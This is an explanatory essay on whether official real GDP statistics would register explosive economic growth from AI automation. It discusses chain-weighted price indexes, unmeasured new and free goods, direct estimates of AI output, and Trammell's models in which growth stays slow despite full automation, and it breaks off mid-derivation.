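# Would GDP register explosive growth driven by AI?

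## How does real GDP treat new goods and falling prices?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a given period. Real GDP measures the volume of that production by removing the effect of price changes. Governments report economic growth as the growth of real GDP, which has long stayed near 2% a year per person in the United States and other rich countries. Some economists expect that AI able to do nearly all human work would raise growth to 30% a year or more. Others doubt that real GDP would show such a change even if it happened, because AI would also bring many new products and make many existing ones almost free.

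### What economists forecast

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same threshold as a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson. Growth is explosive in a year when real gross world product, the GDP of all countries together, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak avoids counting a quick recovery from a crash as explosive growth. The paper defines output as the figures that statistical agencies publish, under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies and with new products included. A forecast of explosive growth could therefore fail because production doesn't grow that fast, or because it does but the published figure barely rises.

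The 30% growth threshold is high even compared with recent work on AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios to 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, but the case for 30% growth depends on machines that can also do physical work, including building more machines.

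Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review revised in September 2025, set out that case. At present machines and workers need each other, so a country that piles up machines soon runs short of people to work with them. Once machines can replace labour, the shortage ends. In the simplest version, total output is what the machines make plus what the workers make, and as the machines multiply the workers' part becomes negligible. What remains is

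Y = AK

where Y is output, K is the number of machines and A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction s of output and turn it into machines, they add sAK machines to a stock of K. The stock grows at the rate s × A, and output grows with it. With a saving rate of 20% and an A of 1.5, growth is 30% a year, less whatever share of the machines wears out. None of this requires any invention after the first such machine. If A rises as well, growth speeds up from year to year: the machines might double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

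In this model, Y is in effect the quantity of a single good, which people can either consume or install as a machine, so it is easy to measure. The review later adds tasks, research and scarce natural resources, but it still treats output as one aggregate. Trammell and Korinek do not ask how a statistical office would compute that aggregate from millions of goods that change in price and quality, many of which did not exist the year before. Trammell (2026) has since taken up this question in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, and argues that an economy could go through the explosion that the model describes without explosive growth of real GDP.

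### From spending to volume

Statisticians start with nominal GDP, which values output at the prices of the period in which it was produced. For new cars, they can multiply the number sold by the average price buyers paid (US Bureau of Economic Analysis handbook, *Estimating Methods*, 2023). Nominal GDP can rise because the economy produces more or because prices go up. To separate the two, statisticians divide spending by a price index called the deflator. If spending rises by 13.4% and prices by 5%, output has risen by 8%, since 1.05 × 1.08 = 1.134.

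The same division works when prices fall. If people spend as much on a good as they did last year but its price has halved, they have bought twice as much of it, and real GDP counts the doubling. At a given level of spending, a fall in price therefore raises real GDP.

However, statisticians can't measure real output just by counting units. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international standard for national accounts, uses "volume" instead of "quantity" because ten cars of one type and twenty of another can't be added up to thirty cars if the types differ in quality. Statisticians therefore adjust for quality. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, they can count each one sold as twice the volume at half the price. An AI service that improves every few months at the same subscription price needs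 the same adjustment, or real GDP will not include the improvement.

It remains to add up the goods. Over a short interval,

growth of real GDP = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + σ₃g₃ + …

where g is the growth of each good's quantity and σ is its spending share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. If a good takes 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to the total. Spending shares serve as weights because a price shows roughly what buyers would give for one more unit. Tap water keeps people alive, but another litre is worth very little to them, and water has a small weight in GDP.

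The formula shows how fast the quantity of AI-transformed goods must grow for total growth to reach the 30% threshold. Suppose the quantity of everything else grows by 2% a year. If the transformed goods make up half of all spending, their quantity must grow by 58% a year. If they make up a tenth, it must grow by 282%, and if they make up a hundredth, by about 2,800%. Their share of spending must also hold from year to year, which is far from certain for goods that are becoming very cheap.

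### Why the United States gave up fixed prices

Spending shares change a great deal over long periods. Until the mid-1990s the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) ignored this and valued each year's output at the prices of one base year, most recently 1987. In *Chain-weighting*, a note published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in December 1995, Steindel explains why the BEA stopped. He imagines a factory that can make either computers or widgets from the same materials and labour. In 1987 a computer sold for more than a widget, but by 1995 the two sold for the same price. If the owner switches from widgets to computers in 1995, the factory's output is worth no more than before, yet real GDP measured at 1987 prices rises.

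Computers had made this a serious problem in practice. Between 1985 and 1995, the price index for office and computing machinery fell by an average of 11% a year while real spending on it rose by 20.9% a year. Old prices gave this fast-growing industry more weight than its share of current spending. Each time BEA moved the base year forward, that weight fell, and so did measured past growth. The move from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered growth in 1982–88 by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year. Steindel's hypothetical economy of potato chips and computers shows how large the effect can be. Over fifteen years, chip production rises by 30%, computer production rises eightfold, and the price of computers falls by seven-eighths. Real GDP grows by 253% at first-year prices but by only 53% at final-year prices.

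Under chain-weighting, BEA calculates growth between two neighbouring years twice, once at each year's prices, and takes the geometric mean of the results, known as the Fisher index. It then multiplies the yearly growth factors together to form a series. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, credit the switch to chain-weighting with removing a major source of bias. The switch also means that the components of real GDP no longer add up exactly to the total.

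When BEA switched to chain-weighting, some critics objected that it was lowering measured growth just as high technology was speeding growth up. Steindel found little quantitative evidence of such a spurt, and noted that simply updating to 1992 prices would also have lowered the figures. Someone who thinks chain-weighting would hide an AI boom could make the same complaint, but going back to old prices is no better a remedy now. In Trammell's example, if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP measured at the old price of juice would be absurdly high, even though people would have gained only free orange juice.

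### A price collapse in numbers

Chain-weighting works well when prices change by a few per cent between calculations, but less well when they change faster. Suppose an economy spends $100, of which $5 goes to an automated service. Within a year, the quantity of the service rises to 20 times its original level and its price falls by 95%, while the quantity of everything else grows by 2% at constant prices.

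| | Price, year 1 | Quantity, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Quantity, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated service | $1.00 | 5 | $0.05 | 100 |
| Everything else | $1.00 | 95 | $1.00 | 96.9 |

Nominal GDP rises from $100 to $101.90, or 1.9%. For real GDP the answer depends on the formula:

- At year 1 prices, output goes from $100 to $196.90, growth of 97%.
- At year 2 prices, it goes from $95.25 to $101.90, growth of 7%.
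- The Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two, gives 45%.
- A Törnqvist index, which averages the logarithmic growth rates of the goods using the mean of their old and new spending shares, gives 18%.

On every one of these measures, real GDP grows much faster than nominal GDP, even though spending on the service has not changed. A price collapse does not by itself hide growth. How much growth real GDP registers depends on the service's share of spending. If that share had been 0.5% throughout, the Törnqvist figure would be 3.5%; at 20%, it would be 85%. The share depends on how buyers respond to the lower price. If the same fall in price had raised purchases only fivefold, the share would have dropped from 5% to 1.3% and growth would have been 7%. If the price collapsed again the following year, the service's starting weight would be 1.3%.

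The spread between the formulas matters just as much, since 45% is explosive growth and 18% is not. Year 1 prices value each of the 95 additional units at a dollar, though people bought most of them only because the price had fallen. If year 2 prices are used instead, even the first of those units is valued at five cents. United Nations statisticians regard neither set of prices as superior in principle and recommend formulas that treat both years alike. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes both do this and agree closely for ordinary price changes, but they disagree here because the calculation covers a twentyfold price change in a single step. If the price and quantity moved steadily through the year, a statistical office that applied the Fisher formula every quarter and chained the results would report growth of about 20%. With monthly calculation, it would report between 18% and 19%. Most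 of the 45% therefore results from the long interval, which in this case makes growth look faster than it was.

### Goods with no earlier price

More frequent calculation does not help with a new good, because there is no earlier price to compare with its first one. In economic theory, the earlier price is the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good, which nobody observes. A statistical office can add the good at its launch price and track the price from there, but the deflator then misses the fall from the unobserved price to the launch price.

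Suppose a new device launches at $200 and a million people buy one. Nobody would have paid more than $1,000 for it, and demand rises in a straight line as the price falls. The buyers spend $200 million on the device and $200 million less on other things. If other prices stay the same, neither the deflator nor real GDP changes. But the buyers would have paid $600 each on average, so they gain $400 million in consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. In an economy with total spending of $10 billion, this gain equals 4% of spending, but real GDP growth for the year does not include it.

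The size of the omission depends on the price at which the good first sells. If the device had gone on sale at just under $1,000 and fallen to $200 in small steps, the deflator would have weighted each cut by the device's share of spending at the time, and chain-weighting would have captured nearly all of the $400 million. Computers came closer to this pattern, with high early prices and a long decline. Trammell notes that the omission is largest for goods that are free from the start, as software often is, because there is no spending to record. Such omissions would become more common if an AI system designed products and immediately sold them cheaply and in large numbers.

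These gaps are the basis for the claim that statistical offices would mismeasure an AI boom by adding new products too late, missing improvements in quality, or collecting prices too seldom to keep up with the change. Erdil and Besiroglu think these errors are unlikely to be large enough to hide explosive growth. If the claim is right, better data and methods could in principle correct the figures.

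Trammell mainly argues that real GDP could grow slowly even if a statistical office knew every price, every quantity and the full value of every new good. As people become richer, they may move their spending from goods that machines have made abundant to newer ones whose quantities grow slowly. Real GDP growth, which averages the growth in each good's quantity weighted by its share of spending, would then stay low even though people had more of everything than before.

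## Would statistical offices fail to measure an AI boom?

Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that AI would transform the economy while published growth stayed far below 30% a year. They accept that statistical offices make mistakes, noting that GDP figures took years to reflect electric vehicles accurately and that a short burst of growth could be missed between two rounds of data collection. But to hide explosive growth, such errors would have to be very large, mostly in one direction, and persistent, even though economists can already predict them. They find it hard to believe that competent statisticians would leave such errors uncorrected.

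### Revisions and adaptation

Their main evidence is the record of revisions. A statistical office bases its first estimate of GDP on incomplete data and revises it as fuller data arrive. Studies of the United States and other G7 countries have found that the later figures are not systematically higher or lower than the first ones. One of these studies, of six comprehensive revisions of US GDP between 1985 and 2009, found that the size of the revisions was largely unrelated to the first estimates.

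However, early and late estimates share most of their methods. If both leave out the benefit of a free app, or treat a better product as just a more expensive one, the two figures will match and both will be too low. Small revisions suggest that partial data are a good guide to full data, but not that either captures new goods. Comprehensive revisions also introduce new methods, which can reveal old errors, but only those that statisticians have since learned to correct.

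Erdil and Besiroglu also expect the offices to adapt, because governments would press them to keep up, their budgets would grow roughly in line with the economy, and they would have better technology. The offices' response to computers is a test of this. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were not showing up in the productivity statistics. According to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), economists took about thirteen years to agree that information technology had contributed a great deal to US growth. In that time BEA introduced chain-weighting and began to count software as investment, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics extended its quality adjustment of computer prices.

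So the offices did adapt, and they were only partly to blame for the delay, because the production and use of computers also sped up in those years. But an economy growing by 30% a year would be thirty times as large after thirteen years, so statisticians would have to change their methods much faster than in the 1990s. Some economists think statisticians are already behind. Riley (2025) warns in *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth* that current assessments of the world's economies may be off by trillions of dollars.

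Erdil and Besiroglu find a weaker version of the objection more convincing, that the statistics will be wrong in a direction nobody can predict. If so, someone confident of explosive growth should be a little less sure that the figures will show it, and someone confident that there will be none should allow for an office reporting 30% by mistake. It is possible for the statistics to overstate growth, as in the earlier example of a price collapse, where an annual Fisher index gave 45% and monthly calculation gave less than 19%.

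They also argue that even if the statistics did fail, this would not refute explosive growth in the sense that matters, because GDP is only a useful proxy for the transformation they have in mind. That is a reasonable view of what is important, but with it they abandon their own definition, which rests on published figures, without offering another measure.

They made their case on measurement in 2023. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the two said that people would consume more of what they already buy, but that most of the expansion would be in the variety of products, as it was in the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, most of the growth would come from new goods, which price indexes measure worst.

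### Products that replace other products

When a product disappears from the shops, statisticians tracking its price must estimate the missing price. If a rival's better product has driven it out, the two are often too different to compare. Statisticians usually assume that the missing price moved in line with the prices of products still on sale. But surviving products are often those that nobody has improved on, so this assumption understates innovation.

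Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, illustrate the problem with a simple economy:

- 80% of goods do not change, and their prices rise by 4%.
- 10% are goods that their own makers improve. Adjusted for quality, their prices fall by 6%.
- 10% are goods that a competitor replaces with something better. Adjusted for quality, these prices also fall by 6%.

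True inflation is 2%, so if total spending grows by 4%, real growth is also 2%. A statistical office that fills in the last group from the other two will measure inflation of 2.9% and real growth of only 1.1%.

"Missing Growth from Creative Destruction" uses market shares to estimate how much US growth official figures miss when new products replace old ones. If new products offer better value than the price index assumes, surviving products should lose customers. Using businesses that opened and closed as a proxy for products, the paper finds that official figures missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013.

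An error of half a percentage point is tiny compared with the 30% threshold, but the error grows as products are replaced faster. Suppose that in one year better products replace half of all goods, at quality-adjusted prices 40% lower, while other prices rise by 4%. If spending again grows by 4%, real output has risen by 27%. A statistical office that assumes all the missing prices changed at the same rate as those of the remaining goods will report no growth. This is an extreme case, because statisticians would have no direct comparison between old and new products for half the economy. But it shows that imputation could hide something close to explosive growth, and that past errors are a poor guide to the possible size of future ones.

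### Goods without a price

Erdil and Besiroglu rely on an estimate of the effect of free goods by Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2017), who found that counting free content would have raised US growth, which averaged 2.5% a year between 1995 and 2014, by only about 0.03 percentage points a year. But their method values free content by what it costs to provide, which is largely paid for out of advertising budgets. A search engine that costs little per user therefore adds little to the estimate, even if its users value it highly.

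GDP-B, a measure developed by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, is instead based on how much users value a service. The researchers offer people money to give up the service for a period, and carry out some of the offers so that participants have a reason to answer truthfully. From the amounts people accept, they estimate the service's consumer surplus and add the growth in that surplus to real GDP growth. They estimate that counting Facebook alone would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. That is more than Nakamura and his co-authors found for all free content, but still very little.

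Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the same approach to generative AI in a 2025 article in the *Wall Street Journal*. Users asked for an average of $98 to go without it for a month. With about 82 million adult users in the United States, that comes to about $97 billion a year, many times what AI companies earned from them. Even if all of this surplus had appeared in a single year, it would have equalled about a third of one per cent of US GDP. To hide growth of 30%, the surplus from free AI services would have to increase by roughly a quarter of GDP every year.

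### The last time economists looked for missing growth

US productivity growth slowed after 2004, just as smartphones and free online services were spreading, and some economists suspected that GDP was missing the benefits. According to *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), two studies of this question (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016; Syverson, 2017) found that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that it did not match the pattern across countries. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf also found that errors in computer hardware prices depressed measured productivity growth more before 2004 than afterwards, so correcting them made the slowdown look worse.

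If a statistical office understates growth by half a percentage point every year, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% will still appear in its figures as a jump from 1.5% to 29.5%. Mismeasurement can hide an AI boom only if the boom itself makes the error much larger, for instance because products turn over many times faster or because a big part of the economy suddenly has prices that statisticians cannot follow. Statisticians may already be unable to follow the prices of AI services.

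### An economy growing by 2,600% a year

Korinek and McKelvey have tried to measure US production of AI directly. They use the electricity consumption of AI data centres, the types of chip installed and the power each type draws to work out how many hours the chips ran. They multiply those hours by the hourly rental price to get total spending on computing for AI. For lack of good data, they assume that companies use half of this computing to train and develop models and half to run them for users.

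They depart furthest from official practice in the deflator they use to measure real output. For models in use, they track the lowest price at which developers could buy a given level of performance on benchmark tests. This price fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as much text each year from a model of the same ability. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by less, about 94% a year, or to a sixteenth. Official statisticians regard quality-adjusted price declines of 20–30% a year as exceptional even in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors. Because spending more than doubled each year while prices fell to a sixteenth, the real output of models in use grew about 39-fold a year. Training output grew about ninefold a year.

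They use these estimates to construct an "AI GDP". They imagine that all AI data centres and laboratories are on an island that imports electricity and labour and sells AI services to the rest of the economy. In 2025 the island produced AI services worth $164 billion and invested $110 billion in training models. After subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour, its GDP was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

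| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP, in 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1,132 billion | $31,213 billion |

Real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% in each year. The last figure in the table, $31 trillion, is larger than the output of the entire US economy. It is what the AI services of 2025 would have cost at the prices of two years earlier, when nobody would have bought them in such quantities, so it does not show that AI became more important than everything else Americans produce.

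The estimate also depends heavily on the deflator, and the link between benchmark scores and economic value is weak. A post on the economics blog Conversable Economist argues that speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to a point and much less beyond it, so a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output need not be a 2,000% rise in value. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this uncertainty and add that people often use an overpowered model for a simple task. They also assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed roughly constant. Since May 2026, Korinek has headed research on the economics of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. He did this work in his other positions, at the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the University of Virginia.

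### Why so little of it reaches GDP

GDP counts final goods, and most AI services are intermediate inputs that businesses use to make something else. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI service and charges a household $1,000 for a contract. Only the $1,000 enters GDP. If the AI becomes ten times better at the same price, measured real GDP rises only if the firm produces more contracts, or better or cheaper ones, and the statistical office records the improvement. A faster-falling deflator for the AI service would raise the AI industry's measured output, but it would lower the law firm's measured contribution to real GDP by the same amount, because the firm would appear to use far more inputs to produce the same contract.

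AI affects GDP directly when households pay for subscriptions or companies invest in data centres. But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated. Economists at the Federal Reserve gave this as one reason it is hard to tell how much AI investment has added to growth, Axios reported. Training a model also counts as investment, although statistical offices do not adjust for quality improvements the way Korinek and McKelvey do.

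Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that all the quality improvements they measure passed straight into final output. Real GDP growth would then have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Added to ordinary growth of around 2%, that would make about 6% in 2025, which is remarkable but far from explosive. AI GDP averaged about 0.6% of US GDP over the two years, and its implied price fell elevenfold between them. A rough calculation that spreads this fall over the year in small, even steps gives a smaller addition to growth, about 1.4 points.

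The effect is this small because AI still accounts for so little spending. If goods making up a tenth of all spending had the same elevenfold fall in price, and the statistics missed it completely, the statistics would fail to record growth of about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu's confidence therefore depends on statisticians noticing such a fall before AI reaches a tenth of spending.

There may not be much of an AI boom for statistical offices to measure yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff study largely completed in June, found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on overall productivity growth appeared small. Korinek and McKelvey themselves do not claim that mismeasurement of AI materially affects headline GDP today.

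### What statistical offices are doing

The US national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Spending on it is spread across cloud computing, software, professional services and other industries. BEA staff have begun to work out how to combine it. Their paper, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), describes how to measure AI production with standard national accounting methods. In June 2026 BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. Arora (2026) expects them to cover activities such as data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. Britain's Office for National Statistics is compiling a similar account, described in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

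Data on AI use go back further, as the US Census Bureau included questions about it in a business survey in 2019. The answers show how hard AI use is to survey. According to Highfill and Samuels, the share of companies that reported using or testing AI rose from 3.4% in 2018 to 5.2% in 2022, while the share that did not know whether they used it rose from 6.7% to 24.6%.

These projects will make AI production easier to see, but a separate account can show it soaring without changing real GDP. To change the real GDP figure, statisticians would need better price measures for AI services and for the many final products that AI improves, which require data that companies rarely publish. New accounting rules also take time. Korinek and McKelvey note that decades passed between the first proposals to treat research and development as investment and their adoption.

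### If AI replaces workers

Korinek and McKelvey give a reason why AI might eventually cause larger measurement errors than the modest ones of the past. Better chips made workers more productive, and free online services were valuable only if people had time to use them. Human labour and attention therefore limited how much these technologies could add to the economy, and how much output the statistics could miss. AI that replaces workers would remove that limit, first in cognitive work and later, with capable robots, in physical work.

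The same change could also make the growth easier to see. New AI models now compete mainly with older ones, which drives prices down almost as fast as output rises. An AI system that can do a person's job competes with that person's wage. Korinek and McKelvey think its price might then fall more slowly or even rise, so growth in AI production would show up much more directly in GDP, perhaps abruptly. On this view, the present gap between AI output and GDP growth is a poor guide to the effects of full automation.

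But prices may fall once AI can supply the work cheaply and in almost unlimited amounts. In *The Great Inflection*, a June 2023 debate with Besiroglu about explosive growth, the economist Matt Clancy expected the sectors that AI transforms most to become cheap and "no longer count for much of GDP" unless demand for them expands dramatically. Trammell argues that this shrinking share of GDP could keep real GDP growth low even if every measurement were perfect.

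## Could correctly measured GDP grow slowly after full automation?

Under full automation, machines can do all the work needed to produce every good, including more machines. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell 2025) describes an economy that automates fully and later has slower real GDP growth than before, although its people are far better off. Trammell extended the argument in August 2026.

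### When real GDP tracks welfare

Real GDP growth is a good guide to welfare if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic. Preferences are homothetic if people spend the same share of their budget on each good however rich they become, as long as relative prices stay the same.

Economists can then describe what people want with a utility function U, a formula that gives a higher number to a bundle of goods that people prefer, and that doubles when the quantity of every good doubles. Buyers adjust their purchases until prices are proportional to marginal utilities, the utility that one more unit of each good adds. A good's share of spending is therefore its marginal utility times its quantity, divided by the sum of that product over all goods. That sum equals U because U doubles when every quantity doubles. So 1% more of a good raises U by 1% times the good's spending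 share, and raises real GDP by the same percentage. Real GDP and U therefore grow at the same rate, as Trammell shows, leaving aside investment, government and trade.

For example, if utility is U = √(x₁x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of two goods, people always spend half their money on each. If the quantity of one good quadruples this year and that of the other quadruples next year, real GDP doubles each year, whichever good grows first.

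Actual preferences are not homothetic. Jaravel and Lashkari point out that economists have known since at least 1857 that demand for goods such as food and housing depends systematically on income. The share of spending that goes to food falls from nearly all for a starving person to almost none for a billionaire.

### An invention that slows growth

Trammell's example has two goods and the utility function

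U = log(x₁) + x₂

Each doubling of good 1 adds the same amount to utility, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. Every additional unit of good 2 adds the same amount of utility. The growth rates below are continuously compounded.

At first only good 1 exists. Its quantity grows by 2% a year, and so does real GDP. When the quantity reaches one unit per person, a breakthrough automates the production of good 1 and makes it possible to produce good 2. The two goods cost the same, and buyers at this point value another unit of either equally, so each person still buys one unit of good 1 and none of good 2.

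For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods rises by 30% a year. A second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2, so all additional capacity goes into good 2. Real GDP grows by 30% a year. By the end, people consume one unit of good 1 and about 66 units of good 2.

Then productivity in good 1 speeds up to 100% a year, while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Every time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its relative price halves, but so does the value of one more unit. Buyers therefore have no reason to move money between the goods, and good 1 keeps its share of 1/67 of spending. Real GDP growth is now

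(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) = 1.5%

Without good 2, real GDP would have grown 100% a year from then on, rising about 22,000-fold over the next ten years. With good 2, it rises by only 16% over the same period. Yet people are much better off with good 2. Under the same utility function, an economy without it would need about 61 more years of 100% growth to become as well off as the economy with it already is in year 14.

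None of this is a measurement error. Good 2 enters the market at a price where demand is still zero, so the statistics miss no consumer surplus at its launch. GDP-B adds the surplus that GDP misses from new and free goods, so it doesn't address this case.

It is less clear why productivity in the newer good should lag when machines do the research. Trammell suggests that having more goods spreads research effort more thinly. If a fixed number of researchers could raise productivity in a single good by 5% a year, they might manage only 1% a year in each of five. Some growth models use the same mechanism to explain why growth has not sped up despite a large increase in researchers. After full automation, however, research effort could grow much faster, and the mechanism would keep holding down productivity growth only if the variety of goods kept pace. Trammell also suggests that where producers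 learn by doing, productivity in a new good may rise slowly at first because the good is expensive and they make few units of it.

### The order of events

If preferences are not homothetic, real GDP also depends on the order in which goods become abundant. Suppose people with the utility function above start with one unit of each good and end with 100 units of good 1 and nine of good 2, regardless of which grows first. If good 1 grows first, it accounts for half of all spending while it grows, and real GDP ends at 50 times its original level. If good 2 grows first, good 1's share of spending has fallen to a tenth by the time good 1 grows, and real GDP ends at only about 8 times its original level.

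For this reason Trammell said in an October 2025 interview with the research group Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". He imagined a second United States that was identical to the real one in 1950 and again in 2025, except that the iPhone arrived in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Chain-weighted real GDP could grow by different amounts in the two countries even if both measured it perfectly.

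Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give an example with food and string quartets. Productivity in food grows by 5% a year and productivity in string quartets, a later invention, by 1%. As people get their fill of food, their spending moves to music, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall to a lower level than if nobody had invented them, although people would have the same amount of food either way.

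### Goods that become free in turn

In the two-good example, growth is slow because the quantity of one good stays fixed. Trammell has another model in which the quantity of every good eventually becomes infinite, yet real GDP growth never changes. He compares the model to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

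The model has an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free on its own date. Until then, its price equals the number of years left. Each good gives utility of 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the quantity consumed, so nobody can get more than one unit of utility from any good. People consume free goods without limit. With the budget Trammell assumes, they spend all their money on goods that will become free within a year. The table shows four of these goods at one moment, with each good's weight in spending relative to the average good.

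| Years until free (and price) | Units bought | Weight in spending | Growth of quantity, per year | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% | 400% |

The last column is the same for every good because weight times growth measures the value of the additional units people buy. A good ten times closer to being free costs a tenth as much, but its quantity rises by ten times as many units a year, so the additional units are worth the same. As each good becomes free, people start buying another, so the pattern of spending across the remaining goods never changes and real GDP grows by 400% a year forever.

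Growth of 400% is explosive, but it depends on the cycle taking one year. In this model, the growth rate is four divided by the number of years between the first purchase of a good and the date it becomes free. Real GDP would grow by 2% a year if the cycle took 200 years, and by 30% if it took about 13. The model therefore shows that the quantity of every good can explode without real GDP growth accelerating. But if AI moved all goods through the cycle ten times faster, real GDP would also grow ten times faster.

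Trammell tentatively guesses that a model of this kind helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He cites James Bessen's finding that important categories of goods took a rising share of spending as they became more abundant, then a falling share once people had nearly enough of them.

*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023, revised October 2025) gives a related explanation without reference to AI. In most growth models, steady growth requires the quantity, quality or variety of goods to increase exponentially, which happens only if past research helps new research by exactly the right amount. Horii shows that adding a constant number of new goods each year can also produce steady growth. Each good's quality-adjusted price must fall relative to newer goods as it ages, and very old goods must take only a limited share of spending. Real GDP growth then equals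 the average rate at which goods become cheaper relative to the newest ones, weighted by spending share.

Suppose every good stays on sale for 20 years, its relative price halves steadily over that time, and people spend equally on goods of every age. Real GDP then grows by about 3.5% a year indefinitely, even though the number of goods on sale never rises and the quantity of any one good never more than doubles.

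Horii thinks real GDP, if anything, tends to understate the gain in welfare because it captures only part of the benefit of new goods, so he does not conclude that this growth is an illusion. He asks whether people would prefer to live 200 years ago with any income they liked. If they would refuse, no amount of money could make up for the missing goods. In an earlier talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell makes the same point about a society whose only consumer good is horses. If no number of horses can match a middle-class life today, no correction to the inflation rate can express the difference.

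### Is this just the Baumol effect?

The Baumol effect is the shift of spending towards goods whose productivity grows slowly, which pulls down overall growth. Economists often cite it as a reason AI might not speed up growth much, because spending would shift to things only humans can do. Jess Riedel argued in a comment on Trammell's 2025 post that the two-good example is essentially the Baumol effect and has little to do with automation or new goods.

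Riedel changed the example so that both goods are available from the start and productivity always grows faster in good 1. People buy only good 1 until they have so much of it that good 2 becomes worth buying. Growth then falls towards the slower rate of good 2. Suppose productivity grows by 20% a year in good 1 and 1% in good 2. If automation made both rates ten times higher just as spending began to shift, growth would still eventually fall from 20% to 10%, but without automation it would have fallen to 1%. Growth looks disappointing only because spending shifted at the same time as automation, and Riedel saw little reason to expect that coincidence. On this view, the past remains a reasonable guide to what AI would do to growth.

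Trammell was happy to call his example "basically Baumol". The usual Baumol argument depends on some important good that only humans can supply, and critics can reply that no such good is in sight, but his version works even if machines can make everything. He also agreed that growth would reliably rise if AI only sped the economy along its existing path. But he expects AI to change the path too, because the advances that automate existing production would also make new kinds of goods possible. This shared cause would bring the new goods and the acceleration together. The new goods would not have to arrive immediately, since an economy growing by 30% a year soon becomes thousands of times larger, and preferences could change character at any point along the way.

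Riedel doubted that full automation would bring many goods that people could never have produced without it, and could think only of contrived examples. Riedel also suspected that Trammell's result required either an odd utility function, logarithmic in one good and linear in the other, or extreme differences in how fast productivity grows. Trammell answered with an early version of the model in which goods become free one after another. That version uses the same utility function for every good, and the quantities of all goods grow explosively.

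That answers the objection about the utility function, but not the one about the past. The model describes steady growth through a continuing succession of new goods, which also describes the last two centuries. If AI speeds up the whole succession, growth rises with it. For growth to stay low, AI would have to increase the variety of goods much more than it speeds up each good's progress from scarce to abundant. Riedel considered slow growth after such a transformation unlikely for another reason: as long as some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring the Andromeda galaxy, the additional capacity will have something to produce.

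Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, thought the outcome would depend on whether people or machines make the new goods. In his view, new goods have historically stayed scarce because they needed a lot of labour. If machines can make the new goods that AI brings, he argued, productivity in making them will not stagnate as it does for good 2. Trammell accepted this as a prediction but replied that his result does not require productivity to stagnate for any good, as the model with free goods shows.

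The Baumol effect can also make real GDP growth overstate gains in welfare. Baqaee and Burstein find that if rising incomes or changing tastes, rather than changing prices, caused the long shift of spending towards slow-growing sectors, the Baumol effect matters twice as much for their preferred measure of welfare as for real GDP growth. That measure judges the whole period by people's final preferences, which give more weight to those sectors.

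### Why Erdil and Besiroglu find that GDP tracks utility

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 paper contains a derivation that seems to rule out Trammell's result. They were answering the objection that people will always want some things done by other humans. They assume the utility function

U = (average of cᵖ)^(1/p)

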